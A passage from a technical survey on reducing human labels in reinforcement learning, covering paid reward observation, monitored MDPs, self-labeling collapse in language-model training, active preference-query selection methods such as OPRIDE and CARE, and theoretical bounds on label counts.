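These numbers exclude the 59 to 101 additional episodes per task that Konyushkova and colleagues labeled to choose among versions of the predictor. The object-insertion task used 16 labeled episodes for training and 101 for choosing a version. The result also depended on how the policy learned. Their main algorithm imitates recorded actions and uses the reward to decide which ones to imitate most, so it can tolerate errors in the reward. Another algorithm, D4PG, failed completely with the learned reward, although it reached reasonable scores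 on two of the tasks with the true reward.

### When seeing the reward has a price

When the agent can request labels, it has to decide which ones are worth requesting. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, makes this decision part of the task. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward. It earns the reward either way, but incurs a fixed penalty each time it chooses to see it. The agent tries to maximize total reward minus penalties.

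The simplest case is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, where the agent may have to pay a fee to see the payouts. Regret is how much the agent loses compared with always playing the best machine and never paying a fee. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret grows like n^(1/2) if seeing the payouts is free and like n^(2/3) if there is a fee. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 versus 10,000, ignoring constants.

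A rough calculation shows where the larger exponent comes from. After m looks, the agent can still confuse two machines whose averages differ by about 1/√m. In a run of n rounds, playing the wrong one for the rest of the run loses up to n/√m, and the looks themselves add a loss proportional to m. The total loss is lowest when m is around n^(2/3), which is 10,000 looks in a million rounds or a million looks in a billion rounds. The best label fraction therefore falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent as the run gets longer.

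The best strategy is to request labels for a while and then stop for good. It is hard to know when to stop, because one more label hardly ever changes which machine looks best. An agent that values labels one at a time will therefore rate them as worthless and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimated how many labels it would take to change which machine looked best, and had the agent keep requesting them as long as that many would cost less than the expected loss from stopping.

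In tasks with several steps, some labels are useless. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing its value can't improve any decision. The researchers tested this on a path of unavoidable steps that ends in a fork, where only the two endpoints are worth asking about. Methods that estimated the value of each label did well there but asked too often on another small task. When labels were expensive on that second task, never asking did remarkably well. They call the work preliminary. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) followed it up by treating the decision to ask for a label as part of the agent's planning.

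An agent might be unable to see its reward for reasons other than a fee. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses a broader framework, the monitored Markov decision process, in which a separate "monitor" determines when the agent sees its reward. The agent may have to press a button first, or stay within a camera's view. Rewards that the agent can't see still count, so the task doesn't change if a supervisor goes home.

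In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen, but also set aside some episodes for trying to see more rewards. Without those episodes, pessimism would keep it away from rewards that it could have seen with some effort. In one test, rewards were visible only 5 percent of the time, and only with the monitor switched on. The agent still found a treasure while avoiding squares whose rewards it could never see, though it took much longer. The proven limit on its mistakes grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. At 5 percent, the limit is 20 times as high as at 100 percent, and the researchers show for a simpler problem that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. Their method beat the previous best one in 43 of 48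 test environments and tied in the rest. However, its pessimism means the agent will never pursue a reward it can't see, even if that reward is larger than the ones it can.

These methods keep a separate count for every situation, so they only work in small worlds. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks for a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot gains a point for watering a dry plant, loses one for watering a wet plant, and loses 0.2 points each time it checks the reward. With a reward model, it soon stopped checking and watered well. When the program counted unseen rewards as zero, the robot checked at every step and never stopped. When the program ignored steps with unseen rewards, the robot kept checking whenever it watered, because it learned only from steps where it had seen the reward.

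The researchers then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. The robot watered almost as well on the right. Nothing in its experience showed that plants on the right needed water, but the network generalized from similar plants on the left. This generalization failed when the researchers put cacti on the right, where each watering carried a one-point penalty that the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although its input distinguished between them.

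As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models tend to disagree about unfamiliar plants. The cautious robot repeatedly samples ten of them and learns from those that predict the worst results. It watered one type of unfamiliar plant a fifth as often as before, and familiar plants slightly more often. If all 500 models make the same mistake, this method won't make the robot more cautious. The monitor in these experiments shows either the true reward or nothing, so they don't test what an agent would do with Christiano's unreliable score display.

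### When a model supplies its own labels

Most recent work on the problem trains language models on questions with checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The answer key serves as the label. Without a key, researchers can sample many answers to the same question from the model and treat the most common one as correct.

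Suppose a model answers a math question eight times, giving 15 five times and the correct answer, 12, three times. Training that rewards the majority answer makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely, so the next vote will probably be even more lopsided. The standard algorithm in these studies compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. In this example, rewarding the majority answer gives every attempt a weight of the same size as rewarding the correct answer would, but with the opposite sign.

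He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all methods that reward a model for its confidence, or for agreement among its own answers, strengthen whatever the model already favored. This helps when the model's confident answers are usually right. In their experiments, performance consistently rose and then fell, and how soon it fell depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. Training on very small sets of questions avoided the fall. So did having the model check answers in domains where checking is easier than solving, though the evidence for this is preliminary.

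Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the cause directly by training one model on majority votes and another on the same kind of votes with the wrong ones removed. The first improved and then collapsed, while the second remained stable. This identifies the wrong votes as the main problem, but removing them required the answer key. Without an answer key, researchers have to guess which self-generated labels to trust.

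One way to learn from unscored episodes is to keep only the labels a model is confident in. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) does this for Atari games and robot tasks in which most steps earn nothing. Its reward estimator gives such a step a reward only if its confidence passes a threshold, and it learns to give the same answer when noise distorts the input. Peak scores were up to twice those of methods without this technique. But a threshold does little to remove wrong labels that the estimator is confident in.

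Another approach is to keep a model from labeling the data it was trained on. Konyushkova and colleagues split their robot recordings in half and trained a predictor on each half. Each predictor then relabeled the half it had not seen, and the researchers trained the next pair on the new labels. After several rounds, even the weaker versions produced good policies, though the best ones hardly improved. Two predictors trained on similar data can still make the same mistake.

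### Adding a few true answers

Simply mixing in a small answer key does little, though it seems an obvious remedy. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 math questions with answers, and it averaged about 39.4 percent on six math benchmarks. Adding 3,000 questions without answers, and rewarding the model's confidence on those, raised the average by 0.6 points.

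Their own method uses an unlabeled question only if its training curve resembles those of the labeled questions. For labeled questions, the curve tracks the share of attempts that are correct, and for unlabeled ones, the share that agree with the majority. This raised the average to 42.6 percent. The best method without any answers reached 38.3 percent with 45,000 questions, which was worse than using the 1,000 answers alone. One weakness is that agreement can also rise because the model is becoming surer of a wrong answer, and the two curves may then look alike.

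With 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled questions, the method beat a model trained on all 45,000 answers. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, also reports beating full supervision with 10 percent of the answers, using a method that learns how correct and incorrect attempts differ in the model's internal features. Removing nine-tenths of the answers is unlikely to improve the training signal. The fully supervised runs probably didn't get everything they could from their answers, so beating them is a weaker result than it sounds.

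Other methods pair the true answers with a separate judge. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labeled examples to recognize valid reasoning. It discards the cases the classifier is unsure about and matches the accuracy of training on 10 to 15 times as many labels. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses a stronger model to score the reasoning on unlabeled questions. Combining those scores with some checkable answers made training more stable and raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points on several tasks. Much of the missing supervision here comes from the judge, which also had to be trained.

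In all of these studies, the researchers decide in advance which questions come with answers. Wang and colleagues instead request answers during training, for up to 20 percent of the questions. They define the value of an answer as the distance between the adjustments that the majority vote would cause and those that the true answer would cause. For the example with 15 and 12, the distance is 5.7, the largest possible for eight attempts. If the majority is right, the distance is zero. If the votes split five to three and nobody is right, it is 2.8, because the true answer would prevent the wrong adjustments without producing any right ones. Answers are therefore most valuable on questions where some of the model's attempts are right but a wrong answer usually wins the vote.

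Calculating this distance requires the answer, so the method, CARE, predicts it from the spread of the model's answers, their length and the model's internal activity. CARE keeps the votes that look reliable, requests answers where the predicted distance is largest, and drops the remaining questions. The table shows average scores on six math benchmarks for models of three sizes.

| Parameters | Votes only | 20% true answers, random | 20% true answers, CARE | All true answers |
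|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Collecting answers for a random 20 percent of questions worked no better than collecting none, because wrong votes on the other 80 percent undid the benefit. Results improved when the researchers discarded those votes and trained only on the collected answers. CARE closed between 55 and 88 percent of the gap between votes and full supervision. On the smallest model, it needed 40 percent of the answers to match full supervision. That 2.5-fold reduction is far smaller than the tenfold reductions that Yang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues report, though the models, questions and fully supervised baselines all differ.

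## Choosing which behavior to ask about

The CARE method requests true answers only for questions where they are predicted to change what a language model learns. The same idea applies to comparisons of behavior. An agent with 1,000 saved clips could show a person 499,500 pairs, but most of the answers would teach it little, because the reward model can already predict them or the two clips are nearly identical. Active learning lets the learner choose which cases a person labels. For comparisons, a program scores many candidate pairs and shows the person only the highest-scoring ones. In simulated control and robotics, the most common scoring rule has a mixed record. Newer rules do better, but programs rather than people have answered most of the questions in the tests.

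### Asking where reward models disagree

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used the common rule, ensemble disagreement. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job, here the method's three reward models. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show. Each model predicts the probability that a person would prefer clip A in each pair, and the program keeps the pairs for which the models' predictions vary most.

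Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk and the program can ask about one of two pairs. In one pair, clip A shows a fast, wobbly walk and clip B a slow, steady one. The three models give the fast walk a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning. The average is 0.5, and the variance (the average squared distance from it) is

(0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3 ≈ 0.107

The other pair shows two steady walks that look almost the same, and the predictions are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45:

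(0.05² + 0² + 0.05²) / 3 ≈ 0.002

The program therefore asks about the fast and steady walks. Whatever the person answers, at least one model's prediction was badly wrong, and the answer can be used to correct that model.

The researchers tested the rule by choosing pairs at random instead and leaving everything else unchanged. They used synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, random pairs worked better. The researchers did not explain these failures, but they called their rule a crude approximation and left better ones to future work.

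Choosing pairs by how much the models disagree can go wrong in several ways. If all three models make the same mistake, their predictions will agree, and the program won't pick that behavior for a human to judge. The highest-scoring pairs may also be near copies of one another, such as ten views of the same fall, so the tenth answer adds little to the first. Models also tend to disagree about unusual behavior. If the robot sometimes ends up thrashing on its back, the program may use many questions to learn which kind of thrashing is worse, although the difference doesn't matter once the robot walks well.

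### Information gain, and noise that no label can remove

A program can be unsure how a person will answer for two reasons. It may not yet know what the person wants, which a label can fix. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. Or the person may be almost equally likely to give either answer, as when comparing two equally good walks, and more labels won't make the next answer predictable. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise.

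Expected information gain measures only the removable part. It starts from the entropy of a prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for even odds and 0 for certainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the three models are equally plausible, then

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the correct model were known. The table adds two more pairs to the walking example.

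| Clip A against clip B | Predicted chance that A wins | Variance | Total uncertainty | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walk, steady walk | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Two similar walks | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | under 0.01 |
| Long strides, short strides | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.027 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Crawl, walk | 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

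A rule based only on total uncertainty would rate the first three pairs equally, even though asking about the two similar walks would teach almost nothing. Disagreement avoids that mistake, but it ranks the question about strides above the one about walking and crawling, while information gain ranks them the other way around. Any answer about strides would leave the best-supported model with only a 47 percent chance of being right. The person will probably prefer walking to crawling, but choosing the crawl would be very informative, because it would raise the third model's chance of being right from 33 to 88 percent.

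Even information gain measures only how much the program learns about the person's preferences, and some of that knowledge may be useless to the agent. The ideal measure would be the expected value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's performance. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this for a realistic task, because it depends on everything the agent might do after the update.

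### From PEBBLE to the first benchmark

PEBBLE, the 2021 method that taught a backflip with 50 comparisons, could choose pairs at random, by disagreement, or by entropy, which favors pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even odds. *B-Pref* then compared these rules on a simulated four-legged robot, along with a rule that spread the questions over different kinds of behavior. Each rule had ten runs, with a program as the rater. Disagreement and entropy beat random choice, but the rule that spread the questions did not, and it also took longer to run.

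The disagreement and entropy rules performed best even though their questions produced more ties, which seem less informative than clear preferences. The benchmark paper suggests that a tie between clips the model was unsure about still teaches it a lot. The benchmark also tested when to ask, and with PEBBLE, neither the 2017 method's falling rate of questions nor a rising one improved much on a constant rate.

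Disagreement became a common default. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used it in every experiment because it had most reliably produced the best policies in the B-Pref comparison. Another 2022 method, RUNE, gave the agent a bonus for visiting situations where its reward models disagreed, so that uncertainty also guided the agent's practice.

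### Asking only about behavior that could be best

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPRIDE* that questions should not be chosen by disagreement about rewards. Suppose two actions lead to a dead end and have very uncertain immediate rewards, while two others lead to good outcomes and have known rewards. A method that looks for disagreement would ask the person to compare the first two. The answer would improve the reward model but not the policy, which should avoid both actions.

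OPRIDE instead looks for disagreement about value, the total reward expected from a situation onward. It trains two reward models and a value model for each, then picks the pair of clips for which the value models differ most on how much better one clip is than the other. Suppose one value model gives clip A 10 and clip B 4, while the other gives them 5 and 9. The first puts A ahead by 6 and the second puts B ahead by 4, so the pair scores 10. If the second model gave 5 and −1, both would put A ahead by 6 and the pair would score 0. A comparison reveals only which clip is better, so it couldn't distinguish between the two models.

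The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pushing an object or closing a door. Each task came with 1,000 recorded attempts, of which 950 consisted largely of random actions, and the program was allowed ten questions about them. Its reported average score on ten tasks was 65.3, where 100 is roughly expert performance, though the ten listed scores average 67.3. A method that chose questions by disagreement averaged 30.4, and one that chose them by a form of information gain averaged 57.0. On the 24 tasks listed in an appendix, the three methods averaged 61.3, 32.9 and 52.5, respectively.

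These methods also differ in more than how they choose questions. To isolate the effect of that choice, Yang and colleagues changed only OPRIDE's rule for choosing questions and kept the rest of the method fixed on seven of the tasks. The scores averaged 58.1 with random questions, 56.8 with questions chosen by disagreement, and 83.5 with OPRIDE's own rule. Disagreement did worse than random questions on four of the seven tasks. About two-thirds of OPRIDE's advantage over random questions came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping an object. On two others, the scores for OPRIDE's rule and random questions differed by less than five points.

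The ten labels do not fully explain the result, however. An algorithm that learns from recordings tends to stay close to the recorded behavior, so it can do fairly well even with a meaningless reward. Yang and colleagues checked this by setting every reward to zero.

| Task | All rewards zero | Ten questions, disagreement method | Ten questions, OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
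| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

On the push task, OPRIDE's labels added less than two points. On both tasks, the disagreement method did far worse than having no reward information at all, so a large lead over it is weak evidence of how much OPRIDE's labels contributed. More questions also helped on a hammering task, where the score rose from 50.3 with ten questions to 79.1 with 30 and then leveled off.

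*UBP2* starts without recordings, which makes the problem harder. The agent learns to predict what its actions will do and plans movements that look promising or would reduce its uncertainty. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, it adds the models' average prediction that one clip will win to the spread of their predictions. This favors clips that look good but for which the predictions still differ.

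On ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1 percent, compared with 60.8 to 62.6 percent for three other methods, including RUNE. These averages cover all of training, so they reflect how quickly a method learned as well as how well it performed at the end. The budgets ranged from 500 labels for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering, and a program using the true reward supplied all the labels. Without the rule for choosing pairs, UBP2's average fell to 69.3 percent, a larger drop than removing any other single component caused. On the door-opening task, choosing pairs by entropy reduced success to 0.1 percent, though entropy had worked well on the four-legged robot.

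Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, also found that questions should focus partly on strong candidates. Their program picks the option that currently looks best and compares it with either another strong option or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. They tested different weightings of these two criteria on a standard two-variable mathematical function. Over 38 runs, equal weighting required the fewest comparisons to find the optimum. This is only modest support for the idea, because a two-variable function is much simpler than a robot task.

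### Asking about what a person taught badly

The methods above start with no information about what the person wants. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations, which can be misleading in places. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright and away from a laptop, but take little care over how close it comes to people. The robot may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and ordinary active learning would use its first questions to correct that mistake.

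Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the mug. An earlier method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain. Almost all the remaining uncertainty concerns the poorly taught features, so the questions focus on them.

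The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, with ten demonstrations and a simulated person. They graded each learned reward by the true quality of the 20 movements it ranked highest. Across 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features, the method beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in a single combination, so the average is a better guide to what a user could expect. The method also beat a version that aimed its questions at the same features but kept the misleading beliefs, so correcting those beliefs also helps.

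Twelve people then answered the system's questions, ten for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Discarding the misleading beliefs clearly improved the learned reward. So did telling people which feature to concentrate on, and doing both helped more than the two effects added together. But the researchers gave the system the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study doesn't test whether it could find them itself. In the simulations, the system sometimes classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught. It then discarded correct information and did worse at first, until the answers replaced what it had lost.

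Directing people's attention to one feature can also hurt performance. When only one feature was poorly taught, the simulated robot improved quickly, then got worse as the questions continued. It could learn from the answers how to treat that feature on its own, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant in the human study was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

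### When a program answers the questions

When synthetic labels are error-free, more labels can remove nearly all of the program's uncertainty, so a rule performs only slightly worse if it fails to separate uncertainty due to labeling errors from uncertainty due to too few labels. That distinction matters much more when people provide the labels. Most of these rules also select close calls, which people probably find hardest to judge, so people might make more errors on the selected pairs than on random ones.

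*B-Pref* includes scripts that imitate some human failings. One gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, another errs mostly on close calls, and a third gives most weight to the end of each clip. PEBBLE and a reimplementation of the 2017 method did well when the labels were correct but often did poorly with the two scripts that made errors. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy comparisons, uses scripted raters from the same benchmark.

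OPRIDE does include one test with people. Fifteen experienced gamers each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, and OPRIDE got the highest score on all five. This is good evidence that the method can handle human answers, but the test used 750 comparisons per game, and the result for ten questions comes only from scripted raters.

### Settings chosen on the test tasks

B-Pref tuned every method separately for each task, and later papers have also chosen settings using the same tasks on which they report results. UBP2 plans either 7 or 11 steps ahead, depending on the task. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, UBP2 succeeded 36.4 percent of the time with 7 steps and 15.0 percent with 11, while RUNE succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

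OPRIDE gives less weight to future rewards when its value models disagree. The chosen setting, 0.7, was the best of six on all four tasks used to compare settings, and those tasks are also part of the full results. On closing a faucet, OPRIDE scored 73.1 at 0.7, but 58.2 at 0.6 and 61.4 at 0.8, both below the rival information-based method's 61.5. On closing a door, OPRIDE stayed ahead at every setting. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to come from tuning alone, but tuning may have enlarged it, especially since the rival methods mostly kept their original settings.

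Tuning also uses information that the label counts don't include. The researchers compared settings by true performance, which a simulator computes without human judgment. For a task with no reward formula, a person would have to judge the behavior each setting produced, which could easily take more than ten answers.

### Features missing from the model

Merker and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a list of features that might matter. If the list for a kitchen robot leaves out the distance to a sleeping cat, every reward function the robot considers will ignore the cat. For two movements that differ only in how close they come to the cat, all the predictions will be exactly 0.5. Disagreement and information gain will both be zero, so the robot will never ask the question that would reveal the problem.

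A neural network has no such list, but every model in an ensemble can still leave out the same factor, as the plant-watering robot's models could with its cacti. Mixing in random questions would help, because their selection doesn't depend on what the models already represent, but it takes a fair number of them. If the cat matters in 2 percent of random pairs, there is an 82 percent chance that it matters in none of ten random questions, and a 13 percent chance that it matters in none of 100. Even if the cat comes up once, the reward model may treat the unexpected answer as a rater's mistake.

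## How many labels are needed in principle

A program needs some minimum number of human labels, however well it chooses its questions. Theorists have worked out limits on this number for simplified agents and raters. In the most important results, the number of labels depends on how complicated the person's goal is, while the amount of practice also depends on how complicated the environment is. An agent can therefore need few labels but a lot of practice to learn a simple goal in a complicated environment.

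In chess, for example, a few labeled positions might be enough to teach a program to recognize checkmate, but learning to force checkmate takes a huge number of games. Nobody has to label those games, because the program can detect checkmate itself. By contrast, a program that picks paintings for someone's wall might need hundreds of labels to learn the person's taste, though carrying out a choice is trivial.

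### Exploring first and asking later

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved a result of this kind for an agent that learns in two phases. As in PEBBLE, the agent first explores, rewarded only for trying new things, and stores what happens. A program then picks the stored actions whose labels would reveal most about the person's goal, and the person labels each one good or bad. The agent then plans using only its stored experience and the reward learned from those labels. The program picks all the actions before receiving any labels, so the person can label them in one batch.

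The proof assumes that every action is either good or bad, with nothing in between. It also assumes that the program knows a family of functions, F, one of which correctly gives the person's chance of answering "good" for each action. For every action, the chance of a correct answer must exceed 50 percent by more than a fixed margin, Δ. Finally, the environment must have a limited number of states or follow a particular linear model. The number of labels is then at most about

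H × dim(F)² / Δ²

leaving out constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, and it appears because the method learns a separate reward function for each step. dim(F) is the larger of two measures of how complicated the family is. One, the eluder dimension, is roughly the longest series of questions in which no answer follows from the earlier ones. The other reflects how many functions it takes to approximate the whole family. For a weighted sum of d features, dim(F) is at most proportional to d.

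A rater who is right 80 percent of the time has a margin of 0.3. If accuracy drops to 60 percent, the margin drops to 0.1 and the bound rises ninefold.

The size of the environment doesn't appear in this formula, and neither does ε, the amount by which the final policy may fall short of the best one. Both affect the number of practice episodes. With S states and A actions, that number is about

H⁴SA / ε² + H³S²A / ε

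Halving ε can quadruple the practice the agent needs, but it doesn't change the bound on labels, because every reward is 0 or 1. Once the program's estimate of the person's chance of answering "good" is within Δ of the true value, the estimate is on the correct side of 50 percent, so the learned reward is exactly right. Any remaining error comes from what the agent doesn't know about the environment.

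In a small simulation with Δ = 0.05, the agent came within 0.01 of the best policy after about 2,000 steps and 150 labels. The formula allows far more labels, since 1/Δ² alone is 400. The agent needed only about 70 labels to come within 0.02, compared with about 200 without active learning. The theorem gives a number of labels that is enough for any accuracy, but a rough policy may need far fewer.

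### Rewards that come in degrees

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for comparisons, with rewards that can take any value. Their reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Leaving out several factors, including episode length, the method needs about

Labels: κ²d² / ε²

Pairs of practice episodes: (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε²

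An earlier method needed a label for every pair of practice episodes, so the number of labels it needed also grew with the size of the environment. The number needed here doesn't grow with the environment, but it does depend on ε, because the program has to estimate how much better one episode is than another.

κ measures how hard it is to infer the size of a reward gap from people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula it equals 2 + e^r + e^(−r), where r is the largest possible gap between two episodes. Suppose there are 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 features. If r is 1, κ is about 5, and the method needs roughly 10,000/ε² labels and 200 million/ε² pairs of episodes. If r is 10, κ is about 22,000 and the label term rises to 190 billion/ε². Nearly every practice episode then needs a label too, and the saving disappears. With a gap that large, the worse episode almost never wins, so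 the answers hardly ever reveal whether the gap is 9 or 10.

Zhan and colleagues address this problem by having raters compare single actions by how well things would turn out if the agent acted perfectly afterward. The gaps between these outcomes are usually smaller, but the rater has to know what perfect behavior would achieve.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need a separate exploration phase. A program scores each episode for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. If all the reward functions that fit the answers so far roughly agree on the score, the program returns it without asking anyone. Otherwise, a person compares the episode with a fixed reference episode several times. The agent needs no more practice than it would with a true reward, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the amount of practice.

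However, the same study includes a case where labels can outnumber episodes. If every combination of state and action can have its own unrelated reward, the bound on comparisons is proportional to H²S²A²/ε², while the number of episodes is proportional to H³SA/ε². With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is at least 100 times as many comparisons as episodes. Part of this gap comes from the method, and the researchers show that a more specialized algorithm can do better. But a reward with 10,000 unrelated values takes many labels to learn under any method. The large savings depend on the goal being simpler than the environment. Kong and Yang say this is generally true in practice, which is plausible for a backflip but less obvious for something like a city's transit plan.

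### One bit per comparison

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. After n comparisons, there are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers. If there are more candidate reward functions than sequences, at least two candidates produce the same sequence, and the answers can't distinguish them. Singling out one of M candidates therefore takes at least log₂ M comparisons.

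For a million candidates, log₂ M is 19.9, so the program needs at least 20 comparisons. It can reach that minimum only if each comparison splits the remaining candidates in half. If 99 percent of the remaining candidates agree on the answer to every comparison, each one provides only about 0.08 bits on average, and the program needs about 250.

The minimum number of comparisons grows slowly with the number of candidates. Twenty features with ten possible weights each give 10²⁰ candidates, which require at least 67 comparisons. The OPRIDE experiments used ten comparisons per task, which can distinguish at most 1,024 goals. Ten can be enough because many reward functions lead to the same behavior and because, as the zero-reward tests showed, an agent can learn something from the recordings alone.

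Mistakes raise the minimum. If a rater gives the wrong answer with probability p, independently each time, a comparison carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The table shows roughly how many comparisons it takes to pick out one of a million candidates almost certainly, even with ideal questions.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Most information per comparison | Minimum comparisons |
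|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 38 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 72 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 687 |

For small margins, the information per comparison is about 2.9Δ² bits, so the minimum grows with 1/Δ², just as Kong and Yang's bound does.

A simple way to handle mistakes is to ask each of the 20 questions seven times and accept the majority answer. With a 10 percent error rate, that takes 140 comparisons and gives about a 95 percent chance that all 20 majorities are right, if errors are independent. But someone who misreads a clip once may well misread it again. Wang, Liu and Jin doubt that one person would judge repeated copies of the same pair independently. The same concern applies to their own method, which also repeats questions.

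### Features and coverage

A reward function usually isn't one of a fixed list of candidates. If it is a weighted sum of d features, the weights can take any value, and the program can only estimate them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound on the error after n comparisons:

C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

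C is a constant and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10 features, 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.11. Halving it takes 4,000 comparisons in total. With 100 features, reaching 0.11 takes about 7,900 comparisons.

This bound measures error only in the ways the compared options differed. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on speed and noise. If both clips in every pair are equally noisy, the answers depend only on speed, and even a million comparisons can't show how noise affects the reward, even if some pairs are louder than others. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires two kinds of coverage. The recorded behavior must show what actions do, and the compared pairs must differ in every feature that could affect the reward.

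Uneven coverage can also mislead the agent. Suppose people compare routes A and B thousands of times but compare route C with another route only once, and C happens to win. A program that ranks routes only by their estimated values may put C first, and more comparisons of A and B will never correct that. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that in some cases a policy chosen this way falls at least 0.1 short of the best one on average, however many comparisons it has. A pessimistic policy, which marks down options with little data, keeps improving at the rate in the formula, provided the comparisons cover good behavior well enough. Zhan and colleagues plan for coverage before any labeling by choosing pairs of policies that differ in ways earlier pairs didn't.

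A language model may hardly ever give the best answer. If that answer appears once in 10,000 samples, raters probably won't see it among the first few hundred. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from comparisons collected in advance. The limit depends on coverage and the number of dimensions. This is another reason to keep collecting labels during training, since better answers become more common as the model improves.

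Yang and colleagues proved that the error of a theoretical version of OPRIDE is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows, but is larger if the recordings cover good behavior poorly. The second shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Beyond some point, then, more comparisons can't make up for poor recordings.

### Bounds for particular problems

A worst-case bound can greatly overstate how many labels an easy problem needs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) derives a bound that adapts to the problem. The program gets a fixed set of pairs and has to predict people's preference correctly for every one. The main term in its label count is proportional to a quantity called ρ*. For each pair, Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty about the reward gap by the true gap and square the result. ρ* is this number for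 the hardest pair when the program divides its questions among the pairs in the best possible way. They also prove that any method with the same guarantee needs at least ρ* labels times a constant that depends on the largest gap, which limits how much this term can be improved.

In one example, each of d pairs tests a different feature. The reward gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is ε. Labeling every pair to the same level of certainty takes about d/ε² labels, while labeling each pair only until the preference is clear takes about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

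The researchers chose this example to bring out the difference, but it also shows how many labels close calls need. Half of the 200 labels go to a single pair, and a gap of 0.01 would require 10,000 labels for that pair alone. No number of labels would settle an exact tie, so the proof assumes there are none. An agent often loses little by getting a close call wrong, so settling every pair may waste labels. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all the answers, not just find the best one, but they leave open how its accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

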